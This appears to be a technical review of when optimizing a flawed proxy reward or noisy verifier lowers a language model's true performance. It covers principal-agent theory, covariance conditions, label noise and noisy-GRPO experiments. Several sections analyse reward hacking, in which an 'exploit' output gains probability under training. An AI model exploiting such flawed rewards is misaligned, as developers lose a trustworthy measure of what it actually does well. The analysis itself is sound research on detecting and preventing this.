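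Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, identified conditions under which it is best to offer no incentive. One of their examples is a controversy over paying teachers based on students' test scores. Critics expected this to make teachers neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication in favor of the basic skills on the test, and preferred a fixed wage.

The formal result concerns a building contractor who divides time between finishing promptly and attending to detail. The homeowner can measure only promptness. The contractor takes some pleasure in the work, and for a fixed wage will put in a certain number of hours and divide them as the homeowner asks. An extra hour is equally burdensome whichever task it goes to, and a job done with no attention to detail is worth nothing. Under these assumptions, any bonus for promptness, however small, leads the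 contractor to spend every hour on promptness, which makes the job worthless. A bigger bonus only increases the hours spent on promptness. This holds even if the homeowner can measure promptness perfectly.

The collapse is so abrupt because hours on one task substitute perfectly for hours on the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more general formula. Without the terms for risk, the best bonus on a measured task is

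$$B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

where $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task, $C_{12}$ is how much harder effort on one makes the other, and $C_{22}$ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the agent does more of it. If drilling basic skills makes it easier to teach reasoning, $C_{12}$ is negative and the best bonus goes up. If the two compete, it goes down. It can even become negative, so that the best contract would penalize a useful activity.

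George Baker showed in 1992 that when an accounting system gives the wrong weights to different contributions to profit, the employer does best to weaken the incentive. In papers from 2000 and 2002, he examined what makes a measure good. A measure is useful if the actions that raise it also raise true value. Gibbons explains why correlation with true value is not enough. A division's earnings and the firm's stock price may move together because the business cycle affects both, yet a bonus on earnings still leads managers to neglect the long run.

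Gibbons sets this out in a model with two tasks, and Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, extends it to any number. The agent chooses an amount of effort for each task, written as a vector $a$. True value is $f \cdot a$, the measure is $g \cdot a$, and the effort costs the agent $|a|^2/2$. An agent who earns $b$ for each unit of the measure chooses $a = b\,g$. The surplus, true value minus the cost of effort, is then

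$$S(b) = b\,(f \cdot g) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,b^2\,|g|^2$$

The gain from an incentive, compared with having none, peaks at strength $b^* = f \cdot g/|g|^2$ and falls back to zero at $2b^*$. Any incentive stronger than $2b^*$ is worse than none. If $f \cdot g$ is zero or negative, every positive incentive is worse than none.

Suppose a writer can spend effort on checking facts or polishing the prose. Each unit of effort spent on checking is worth 1, polishing is worth nothing, and the measure counts both equally. Then $f = (1, 0)$, $g = (1, 1)$ and $b^* = 0.5$.

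| Incentive $b$ | Fact-checking | Polishing | True value | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | −0.75 |

A measure that counted only fact-checking could produce a surplus of 0.5. Budde shows that a distorted measure can achieve at most a fraction of the ideal surplus equal to the squared cosine of the angle between $f$ and $g$, which is one half here. If polishing did harm, say −2 per unit because it hid mistakes, $f \cdot g$ would be −1, and even the weakest incentive would be worse than no incentive.

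### From employees to models

All these results assume that the agent does something worthwhile without an incentive, or at least nothing harmful. The contractor already does some good work for a fixed wage, so a bad incentive can reduce it. For a language model, the equivalent is what the starting model can already do. If it gets every question wrong, even a bad reward can't make it do worse overall on those questions.

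The break-even point at $2b^*$ is harder to transfer to a model. In the table, true value rises from each row to the next, and the strongest incentive is worse than none only because of the writer's effort. A model has no effort cost. The KL penalty has a similar form, since it is roughly quadratic for small changes and $1/\beta$ plays the role of $b$, but its purpose is to limit the change, and a large divergence is not in itself a loss to a developer who cares about the quality of the outputs. With the penalty in place of the effort cost and $f \cdot g$ positive, this linear model would predict that stronger optimization always raises true value. The case where $f \cdot g$ is negative does transfer, because true value itself falls.

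In real training runs, true value often rises and then falls. Without an effort cost, this can happen only if the relation between the measure and true value changes during training, or if one kind of improvement crowds out another. Crowding out is plausible, since a model's probabilities must sum to one and a reply has limited room. The contractor with limited hours is a closer analogy here than the writer, whose two tasks don't interfere. Gibbons notes that his cost function excludes competition for the agent's attention.

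Budde's more general cost function allows for it. For example, suppose the measure counts polishing twice as heavily as fact-checking, and effort costs $a_1^2 + 1.5\,a_1 a_2 + a_2^2$, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are changes from what the writer does unpaid. The measure still rewards fact-checking, and $f \cdot g$ is still positive. But each unit of incentive now raises polishing by 1.43 and lowers fact-checking by 0.57, so true value falls from the start. Budde concludes that what matters is how well the agent's resulting actions match the goal, and that this depends on the agent's costs as well as the measure. Something similar may be true of models, which differ in what they can easily change.

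Incentive strength also works differently in reinforcement learning. An employer strengthens an incentive by paying more per unit, but doubling every reward in GRPO changes nothing, because the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation. The closest counterpart to $b$ is how far the optimization goes, which depends on the number and size of the updates and on $1/\beta$. An employee who has read the contract can choose whatever pays best right away, whereas reinforcement learning can only reinforce outputs that the model produces. A badly misaligned reward may therefore do no damage until the model produces an output that exploits it.

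## The condition under which a step toward the signal lowers true value

In the linear incentive model, even the weakest incentive lowers true value when $f \cdot g$ is negative. A language model assigns a probability to every output instead of dividing effort between tasks, and optimization shifts probability toward outputs with high scores. Whether a small shift raises or lowers true value depends on the covariance between score and true value among the outputs the model currently produces.

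### The covariance identity

With $s = 1/\beta$ as the strength of optimization, the ideal solution of penalized reinforcement learning is

$$\pi_s(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{sU(y)}}{Z(s)}, \qquad Z(s) = \sum_z \pi_0(z)\,e^{sU(z)}$$

The derivative of $\log Z(s)$ is the current average score, so

$$\frac{d}{ds}\log \pi_s(y) = U(y) - \mathbb{E}_s[U]$$

An output gains probability if its score is above the current average and loses it otherwise. Multiplying both sides by $\pi_s(y)V(y)$ and summing over all outputs gives

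$$\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathbb{E}_s[V] = \sum_y \pi_s(y)\big(U(y) - \mathbb{E}_s[U]\big)V(y) = \mathrm{Cov}_s(U, V)$$

*Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) uses this identity to work out how fast optimization moves a model into a set of hard cases. With U in place of V, the right side becomes the variance of U, which is never negative, so proxy reward never falls. True value has no such guarantee. Its total change up to strength $S$ is

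$$\mathbb{E}_S[V] - \mathbb{E}_0[V] = \int_0^S \mathrm{Cov}_s(U, V)\,ds$$

Evolutionary biologists know a more general version as the Price equation. In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, Frank (2025) writes the change in a population's average trait as the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, plus a term for changes in the trait within each type. Here the types are outputs, the trait is true value, and scores determine fitness. The extra term is zero because training doesn't change the true value of a given output.

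Suppose a model starts out giving an ordinary reply 70% of the time, a good reply 29% and an exploit 1%. Their scores are 0, 1 and 2, and their true values are 0, 1 and −1.

| Strength $s$ | Good replies | Exploits | Covariance | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 1% | +0.18 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 50% | 5% | +0.14 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 63% | 16% | −0.14 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 55% | 38% | −0.44 | 0.17 |

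True value peaks at about 0.50 near $s = 1.5$, where the covariance crosses zero and overoptimization begins. At $s = 2$ the model is still much better than it was at the start. By $s = 3$ the losses since the peak exceed the earlier gains, which is net harm. This proxy meets Laidlaw and colleagues' requirement of a positive correlation under the base policy, but such a correlation guarantees only that the first small step helps.

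Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, express the whole change as a single covariance under the starting model:

$$\mathbb{E}_s[V] - \mathbb{E}_0[V] = \mathrm{Cov}_0\!\left(V,\; \frac{e^{sU}}{\mathbb{E}_0[e^{sU}]}\right)$$

Anyone who can score the starting model's outputs by both U and V can therefore estimate the effect of ideal training before doing any training. In experiments on summarization and safety, which used the same reward as both U and V, the estimates usually settled within a thousand samples per prompt. They settled more slowly at small $\beta$, where a few rare, high-scoring outputs dominate. In the example above, a sample of 100 replies would miss the exploit 37% of the time.

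Monteiro Paes and colleagues also derive a formula for the effect of a flawed proxy, which they present as an explanation of reward hacking. But the formula compares training on the proxy with training on the true reward, so it doesn't show whether training on the proxy is worse than not training at all.

### Right-or-wrong verifiers

For a verifier, U and V are both 0 or 1. Let $q$ be the share of right answers, and let TPR and FPR be the shares of right and wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Then $\mathbb{E}[UV] = q\,\mathrm{TPR}$, and

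$$\mathrm{Cov}(U,V) = q\,\mathrm{TPR} - q\,\big[q\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-q)\,\mathrm{FPR}\big] = q(1-q)\,J$$

The change has the same sign as $J$. The factor $q(1-q)$ affects only the speed of the change, which is highest when half the answers are right.

If the errors are random, J stays the same as the model changes, and reweighting by the average reward multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e^{sJ}$. At $\beta = 0.5$, a model that starts at 40% accuracy would reach 83% with a perfect verifier and 73% with one whose J is 0.7. The checker that was right only 20% of the time has a J of −0.6, which is why it lowered a model's accuracy from 60% to 31%.

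The sign of J also determines whether accuracy rises or falls when developers fine-tune a model only on accepted outputs. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) proves that imitating the outputs a proxy reward counts as successes raises true performance if the proxy and true rewards' advantages are positively correlated under the current policy, and lowers it if they are negatively correlated. For a verifier, the share of right answers, $q$, changes by $q(1-q)J$ divided by the acceptance rate. In the earlier table of 100 answers, the verifier accepted 36 right and 12 wrong ones, so the change is $0.4 \times 0.6 \times 0.7 / 0.48 = 0.35$. Accuracy rises from 40% to 75% (36 out of 48).

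Ideal reweighting acts on the answers to each question separately, so whether it raises or lowers accuracy depends on J within each question. Suppose a model gets an easy question right 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time. On the easy question, the verifier accepts 95% of right answers and all wrong ones. On the hard question, it accepts no right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Over both questions together, it accepts 85.5% of right answers and 14.5% of wrong ones, which gives a fairly high J of 0.71. Within each question, however, J is −0.05, so reweighting lowers accuracy on both.

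If a verifier always gives the same text the same verdict, reweighting cannot change the proportions among accepted answers, so accuracy on a question moves from its starting level toward the share of accepted answers that are correct. That share is above the starting level whenever J is positive, so under ideal reweighting a positive J rules out net harm on that question, even if the errors are structured. Egashira and colleagues produced collapses despite a positive J. Those collapses must have come from differences between real training and this ideal.

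### Scores with normally distributed error

Reward models give scores on a continuous scale. If $U = V + X$, where X is the error, then $\mathrm{Cov}(U,V) = \mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Cov}(V,X)$, and a small step toward the signal lowers true value exactly when

$$\mathrm{Cov}(V,X) < -\mathrm{Var}(V)$$

This condition means that a regression of the error on true value has a slope below −1. For each point of true value an output gains, the error subtracts more than one point from its score on average, so better outputs tend to get lower scores. For a verifier, the condition holds when the false-positive and false-negative rates add up to more than 1, which is the same as a negative J.

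When V and X are jointly normal, exponential reweighting shifts their means but leaves their variances and covariance unchanged. True value therefore changes at a constant rate, and a signal that helps at first helps throughout. The signal lowers true value when the correlation between V and X is below $-\sigma_V/\sigma_X$, where $\sigma_V$ and $\sigma_X$ are their standard deviations. With $\sigma_V = 1$ and $\sigma_X = 2$, this threshold is −0.5.

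| Correlation of V and X | Cov(V, X) | Cov(U, V) | True value gained per point of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | +0.20 |
| −0.4 | −0.8 | 0.2 | +0.06 |
| −0.5 | −1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.6 | −1.2 | −0.2 | −0.08 |

The last column is Cov(U, V) divided by Var(U). Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, find the same ratio for an optimizer that keeps only outputs scoring above a rising threshold. They call the normal case benign because true value keeps rising even as its correlation with the score fades among the remaining outputs. They assume that true value varies more than the error does. This rules out the harmful case, because the correlation between true value and error would have to be below −1, which is impossible. The last row of the table violates this assumption, and true value falls without limit in that row.

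If the error is independent of true value, Cov(V, X) is zero and a step toward the signal cannot lower true value. This holds even if the distributions are not normal. Because $e^{sU} = e^{sV}e^{sX}$, reweighting keeps V and X independent, and true value rises at the rate Var(V) all along the path. At a given $\beta$, true value is the same as if training had used V itself, though the KL divergence is larger. The argument requires the average of $e^{sX}$ to be finite, which fails for heavy-tailed error. Selecting by threshold can stop raising true value, even when the error is independent. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) gives a case in which true value is uniform between 0 and 1 and the independent error is exponentially distributed. As the threshold rises, average true value reaches a plateau and stays there.

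A fixed bias matters more when outputs are alike in quality. In the row with a correlation of −0.4, the signal still helped. If $\sigma_V$ shrinks while the error keeps its spread and its correlation with true value, the same reward model does harm once $\sigma_V$ drops below 0.8. At 0.5, Cov(U, V) is $0.25 - 0.4 = -0.15$. A preference for long replies might do little damage when a model's replies range from useless to excellent, but a lot when they are about equally good and differ mainly in length. For a verifier with fixed error rates, Var(V) and Cov(V, X) shrink by the same factor, so learning slows but does not reverse.

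### The J = 0 boundary in GRPO

Rad and colleagues worked out how the share of bad answers, $p = 1 - q$, changes under GRPO with random verifier errors. The average advantage of a right answer exceeds that of a wrong one by $J/\sigma(p)$, where $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the verdicts. For a model that chooses between one right and one wrong answer, with learning rate $\eta$, this leads to

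$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

With several right and wrong answers, the equation gains a positive factor that is smaller when the answers are spread more evenly, so the sign still depends only on J. The share of bad answers falls toward zero if J is positive, rises toward one if J is negative, and has no systematic drift if J is zero. Because of the squared terms, learning is very slow when nearly all answers are wrong.

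The equation predicts that, for any positive J, noisy training eventually reaches the same accuracy as clean training. Rad and colleagues call this a change of "rate, not fate". The prediction assumes no KL penalty. With a penalty, they find that the model settles at an intermediate accuracy, which is still above the reference model's when J is positive. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove for a closely related model of training that this final accuracy is strictly lower than with clean rewards, however long training lasts. When J is positive, random error therefore permanently limits the gain from training but does no net harm.

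To test the boundary at J = 0, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. They used 10,239 training problems and 594 validation problems with unit tests, and flipped the tests' verdicts at chosen rates. Each run lasted 1,410 steps, with eight attempts per problem and no KL penalty. The table gives averages over five runs. The starting model solved 12.8% of validation problems on the first attempt.

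| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The boundary falls where the equation predicts. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones with positive J would have caught up with the clean one. In the equation, the speed of change is proportional to J, but the loss at J = −0.1 was far larger than this suggests. A slightly misleading verifier destroyed nearly all of the model's ability, while a J of 0.3 added at most 3.2 points. Rad and colleagues suggest that deteriorating models may write longer answers, which exceed the length limit and automatically get no reward. These extra false negatives would lower the effective J further.

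At a J of 0.3, false positives do more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues say this supports their theory, citing its prediction that errors eventually die out like $1/t^2$ without false negatives and like $1/t$ with them, but that prediction favors the verifier that makes only false positives. The factor $1/\sigma(p)$ is a better explanation. At 12.8% accuracy, the verifier that makes only false negatives accepts about 4% of answers, and the one that makes only false positives accepts about 74%. The standard deviations are 0.19 and 0.44, so GRPO's normalization makes the push toward right answers 2.3 times as strong with the first verifier. With only eight attempts, the ratio drops to about 1.25, because most groups then contain no accepted answer and add nothing to training. The equation also implies that the advantage reverses once accuracy passes 50%, so false positives may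 not always be the more harmful error for a strong model.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied unit tests with naturally occurring errors. The original tests for MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, number about three per task and let some wrong programs through. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B for 400 steps on these tests, and separately on a set of about 105 extra tests per task, with five runs of each. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, and close to half of the false positives were programs with real bugs. Both versions still improved on the starting model, and their accuracy on new tasks differed by only 0.2 points. The rate at which wrong programs earned rewards started at its long-run level and didn't grow. One would expect these results from a verifier with positive J whose errors the model doesn't learn to exploit, though the models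 were small and the runs short.

### When the gradients disagree

A real network cannot adjust the probability of each output separately. Training moves its parameters $\theta$ along the gradient of expected proxy reward, and for small steps true value changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}[V] = \nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[U] \cdot \nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[V]$$

A step lowers true value when this inner product is negative. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) splits the gradient of the proxy into the gradient of true value and that of the error, which it calls the "hacking gradient". Substituting this into the inner product gives a condition with the same form as before:

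$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[X] \cdot \nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[V] < -\left|\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[V]\right|^2$$

The two tests differ in how they measure distance. Frank describes learning rules as a force multiplied by a metric, which sets how far the force moves each parameter. Ordinary gradient steps treat all parameters alike, while natural policy gradient uses a metric based on the model's output distribution. For a softmax model with a separate parameter for each output, *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives the natural policy gradient update as exactly the exponential reweighting above.

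For the same softmax model under ordinary gradient steps, each output's parameter moves at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage, as Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show. The two tests can then be written side by side:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(U,V) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,A_U(y)\,A_V(y), \qquad \nabla\,\mathbb{E}[U]\cdot\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[V] = \sum_y \pi(y)^2\,A_U(y)\,A_V(y)$$

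Here $A_U(y)$ and $A_V(y)$ are the score and true value of output $y$, each minus its average. Squaring the probabilities gives likely outputs much more weight. One answer with a probability of 20% counts 100 times as much as a group of 100 answers with 0.2% each, even though the group's total probability is also 20%.

Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and one common wrong answer, while the right answers are spread thin.

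| Answers | Probability of each | Verdict | Part of covariance | Part of inner product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 right | 0.3% | Accepted | +0.105 | +0.0003 |
| 1 wrong | 20% | Accepted | −0.030 | −0.0060 |
| 100 other wrong | 0.5% | Rejected | +0.075 | +0.0004 |
| Total | | | +0.150 | −0.0053 |

J is 0.71 and the covariance is positive. Ideal reweighting would raise accuracy from 30% toward 60%, which is the share of accepted answers that are right, but gradient steps lower it. They push the common wrong answer 67 times as strongly as each right answer, and its growth crowds out the right answers even though the verifier accepts every right answer. If training continues, right answers make up about 4% of outputs by the time the common wrong answer reaches 90%, and their share keeps falling toward zero. Rad and colleagues' equation doesn't cover this case because it assumes that all wrong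 answers are equally likely to be accepted.

The example exaggerates the danger because its right answers share no parameters. In a real network, an update that makes one correct solution more likely usually makes similar ones more likely too. Shang and colleagues' general formula includes this by making each output's effect on another proportional to the similarity of their features. Similarity can also do damage if a rewarded wrong answer resembles many other wrong answers.

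Some evidence suggests that the direction of updates matters in practice. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that ordinary training on an exploitable reward drove the proxy reward to about 0.9 within roughly 50 steps. Average true reward peaked at 0.505, fell to 0.190 after one pass through the data and reached zero after two. Restricting updates to a few directions taken from a clean training run delayed the exploit and kept true reward higher for longer. With a single direction, the proxy reward didn't reach 0.9 within 400 steps, though the model also had less room to adapt. Because the method needs a clean run, it is more useful as evidence about the mechanism than as a remedy for developers who have no clean signal.

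A developer who has some trusted data can also use the inner product as a test during training. In *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) use the cosine of the angle between two gradients, which has the same sign as their inner product, to detect when an auxiliary training task starts to hurt the main one. They prove that their method still converges to points where the main task's gradient is zero. The same check could detect when a proxy reward has begun to lower true value, but only on the kinds of questions that the trusted data cover.

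## Random error in labels and rewards

When a verifier's errors are random and its J is positive, an ideal update still moves the model in the right direction, but more weakly. Learning theorists had proved a similar result for labels by the late 1980s, and later work found cases where that result fails.

### Flipped labels

Suppose a classifier sorts inputs into two classes and gets a share $e$ of them wrong. Someone then flips each label with probability $r$, regardless of the input. Where the classifier is right, it now disagrees with the label if there was a flip, which has probability $r$. Where it is wrong, it disagrees unless there was a flip, which has probability $1-r$. Its measured error is therefore

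$$(1-e)\,r + e\,(1-r) = r + (1-2r)\,e$$

As long as $r$ is below one half, the measured error rises with the true error, so the best classifier on noisy labels is also the best on clean ones. But the noise shrinks the differences between classifiers. With 40% of labels flipped, classifiers with true errors of 5% and 15% have measured errors of 41% and 43%.

Smaller differences take more data to detect. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning from Noisy Examples*, proved that a learner choosing among $N$ rules can pick the one that disagrees least with the noisy labels, and with probability $1-\delta$ its true error will be at most $\varepsilon$, given

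$$m \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2\,(1-2r)^2}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

examples. Flipping 40% of the labels multiplies this number by 25, and flipping 45% multiplies it by 100.

More classes make room for more noise. If there are $K$ classes and a flipped label is equally likely to land on any of the others, the measured error becomes

$$r + \left(1 - \frac{rK}{K-1}\right)e$$

This rises with $e$ as long as $r < (K-1)/K$, which is 90% for ten classes. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry, 2017) proved that the same threshold applies to any loss whose sum over all $K$ possible labels is constant. Mean absolute error has this property, but the usual loss, $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, does not, because a confident prediction can make it arbitrarily large on a wrong label.

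The two-class result also requires both classes to have the same flip rate. Suppose a laboratory misses 60% of diseased samples and never labels a healthy sample diseased. Its labels are informative, but it labels most diseased samples healthy, so the classifier with the lowest measured error labels every sample healthy. Training on these labels could make a model lose its existing ability to detect the disease. This error is structured by the definition used here, because it depends on the question, though statisticians often count it as random noise. For a diseased sample, the right answer matches the label 40% of the time and the wrong answer 60%, so J for that question is −0.2.

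Deliberate errors do much more harm than random ones. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li (1993) let an adversary replace a share $\beta$ of the examples with anything. For nearly any learning problem, reaching a true error of $\varepsilon$ requires $\beta < \varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. To see why, suppose two rules differ only on one kind of input, which makes up 10% of cases. An adversary who controls one example in eleven can match every correctly labeled example of that kind with a wrongly labeled copy, and no amount of data will show which rule is right. So a learner aiming for 10% error can tolerate at most about 9% malicious examples, but almost 50% randomly flipped labels.

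### Noisy labels in practice

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, added 100 randomly labeled examples for every clean one in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A network trained on this data still classified more than 90% of test images correctly. About 10.9% of the labels for a given digit were correct, while each wrong digit received about 9.9%. That difference of one percentage point was enough for the network to learn the digits, although networks needed considerably more data as the noise increased.

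Human errors are less evenly spread. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2022), Wei, Zhu and colleagues had three crowd workers relabel each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The noisiest version of the resulting dataset, CIFAR-10N, uses a wrong label wherever any of the three workers gave one, so about 40% of its labels are wrong. Standard training on it gave about 78% accuracy, compared with 93% on clean labels. They found that the mistakes depended on the individual image, which made them harder to handle than synthetic flips. Even so, 78% is far above the 10% expected from guessing, so training on these labels was still much better than not training at all.

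### A kind of learner that random noise defeats

The label-flipping result concerns the classifier with the lowest error, which a practical algorithm may not find. Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters*, studied boosting, which builds a classifier as a weighted sum of simple rules. Many boosting algorithms choose the weights by minimizing a convex loss. For every such algorithm and every noise rate above zero, they constructed a dataset that the algorithm learns easily from clean labels but classifies with only 50% accuracy when it trains on labels randomly flipped at that rate.

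Their construction needs only four examples, all from the positive class, and two features. The last column below comes from minimizing the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-\text{score}})$ for a positive label, when 10% of labels are flipped. A positive score means a correct classification.

| Example | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Score after noisy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | +2.45 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.10 | +0.98 |
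| C (two copies) | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.14 |

Feature 1 is positive for every example, so a classifier that uses it alone is always right. With clean labels, the learner can keep increasing the weight on feature 1, which raises all the scores. With noise, one in ten copies of A has a negative label, and a very high score on those copies produces a large loss. This holds the weight on feature 1 at about 2.45, which contributes only 0.05 to the scores of B and C. The learner can then reduce its total loss by putting a large weight on feature 2, because this lowers the loss on B by more than it raises the loss on the two copies of C. As a result, the learner misclassifies both copies of C.

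The learner fails because it has only two weights to adjust. If it could set each example's score separately, it would set them all to ln 9, about 2.2, and classify every example correctly. Large neural networks are much closer to that case, which may be why they tolerate so much noise.

### The optimizer's curse

Random error also distorts a choice among options, even without any training. In *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), Smith and Winkler consider a decision-maker who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option's estimate will be too high on average, because an option is more likely to be chosen if its error is positive. If three options are all worth zero and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the chosen option's estimate averages 0.85.

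The same thing happens in best-of-n selection. Suppose a developer draws 16 replies whose true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and keeps the one with the highest noisy score. If values and errors are independent and normal, the averages are as follows.

| Standard deviation of the error | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0 |
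| 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 5.58 | 0.56 | 5.03 |

In the last row, nine-tenths of the winner's apparent value comes from noise, but the winner is still better than a reply chosen at random. The disappointment measures the error in the forecast, not any harm done by the choice. Smith and Winkler propose shrinking each estimate toward the value expected beforehand. When all the estimates are equally noisy, as they are here, this corrects the forecast without changing which reply wins.

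The curse can do damage when there is a safe option. Suppose a developer knows that the current model is worth 0 and has 16 retrained candidates, each really worth −0.5. If the estimates of the candidates' worth have errors with standard deviation 1, the highest estimate averages about 1.27, so the developer will usually replace the current model with a worse one. Shrinking the estimates toward a realistic expectation for retrained models would prevent this mistake.

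### Random error in rewards

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, prove a similar result for REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm. Independent, zero-mean noise in the rewards leaves the average gradient unchanged. It increases the gradient's variance by an amount at most proportional to the variance of the noise, and this increase shrinks as the number of sampled outputs grows. A systematic bias in the reward adds its own gradient, which sampling more outputs does not remove.

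This means a developer can make up for noisy rewards by buying more of them. Timor and colleagues work out when that is better than paying for more accurate ones. If spending $c$ on each output's reward gives noise with variance proportional to $1/c^p$, then by their bound the most careful annotation is best when $p$ is above 1 and the cheapest is best when $p$ is below 1. Averaging independent annotators gives $p = 1$, so the bound is the same whether the money goes to more annotators per output or to more outputs.

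Flipping a reward $r$ of 0 or 1 with probability $p$ changes its average to $p + (1-2p)r$, so the error doesn't average to zero. Subtracting the group's mean removes the constant $p$ but leaves the factor $1-2p$, which equals J when the two error rates are equal. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that in Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the average gradient is exactly J times the gradient from clean rewards. Sampling noise doesn't shrink with the gradient, so an equally reliable update should need roughly $1/J^2$ times as many answers, the same factor as in Angluin and Laird's bound.

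In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) found almost no slowdown with 40% of verdicts flipped, although the estimate above implies that training should take about 25 times as long. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems with proximal policy optimization, sampling four answers per question. For each question they selected for flipping, they flipped the rewards of all four answers. The model started at about 5% on MATH-500 and peaked at 75.85% with correct rewards and 72.02% with 40% of questions flipped. Both runs leveled off within 150 steps. At 50%, where J is zero and Rad and colleagues predict no systematic learning, training collapsed.

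Another of their experiments suggests why so much noise did so little harm. They rewarded the model for using any of 40 stock phrases of reasoning, such as "First I need to", regardless of its answer. Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then fell as the model's reasoning grew so long that it ran out of space before answering. So most of the improvement from 5% didn't require rewards based on which answers were right. Correct rewards added only 5.6 points to the peak reached with the phrases, and the run with 40% flips gained 1.8 of those points. On this reading, the noise removed about two-thirds of the additional gain from correct rewards, although comparing peak scores makes the fraction rough.

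Lv and colleagues also trained the model on open-ended questions with reward models of different accuracy. When trained with an 85% accurate reward model, the model had a net win rate only 4 points higher than with a 75% accurate one, but 25 points higher than with a 65% accurate one. These errors were not random flips, and the reward models differed in more than accuracy. The least accurate one gave scores that varied about a third as much as those of the most accurate one, so it distinguished less sharply between replies.

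### Flipping whole groups or single answers

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models to write short Python programs with GRPO, using 374 problems from MBPP with three unit tests each and 16 attempts per problem. The reward was the share of tests passed. In their main experiment they flipped every test result for every attempt at a problem with a given probability, and drew new flips each time the problem came up. Before training, Qwen3-8B scored 0.487 on 90 validation problems. The table shows the average of its scores at two fixed points late in training.

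| Groups flipped | Runs | Late score | Difference from clean training, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.890 | n/a |
| 10% | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 4 | 0.355 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

Noise of up to 30% may have lowered the score by as much as four points, or not at all. At 40% the drop is clear, but the model still gained 32 points over its starting score. At 50% the average fell below the starting score, but the four runs had a standard deviation of 0.339, so this could easily be chance.

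Averaging each run's best score instead gives 0.599 at 50%, an apparent gain of 11 points rather than the loss of 13 in the late scores. Plesner and colleagues picked those peaks using the same 90 problems on which they report them, which can inflate the scores through the optimizer's curse, so the late scores are the safer guide.

Some of the gain may again have little to do with correctness. An answer without a proper code block received −0.25, and the experiment never flipped this penalty, so even at 50% the reward still trained the model to finish its answer and present it as code. Early in training, the model often ran out of space before doing so.

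Plesner and colleagues also compared four ways of arranging the flips, all at a rate of 10%. The table gives each run's best score, averaged over runs. Each figure comes from only one or two runs, except in the clean and whole-group rows.

| What flips together | Qwen3-8B | GLM4-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All tests for all attempts | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test for all attempts | 0.893 | 0.891 |
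| All tests for one attempt | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test for one attempt | 0.854 | 0.875 |

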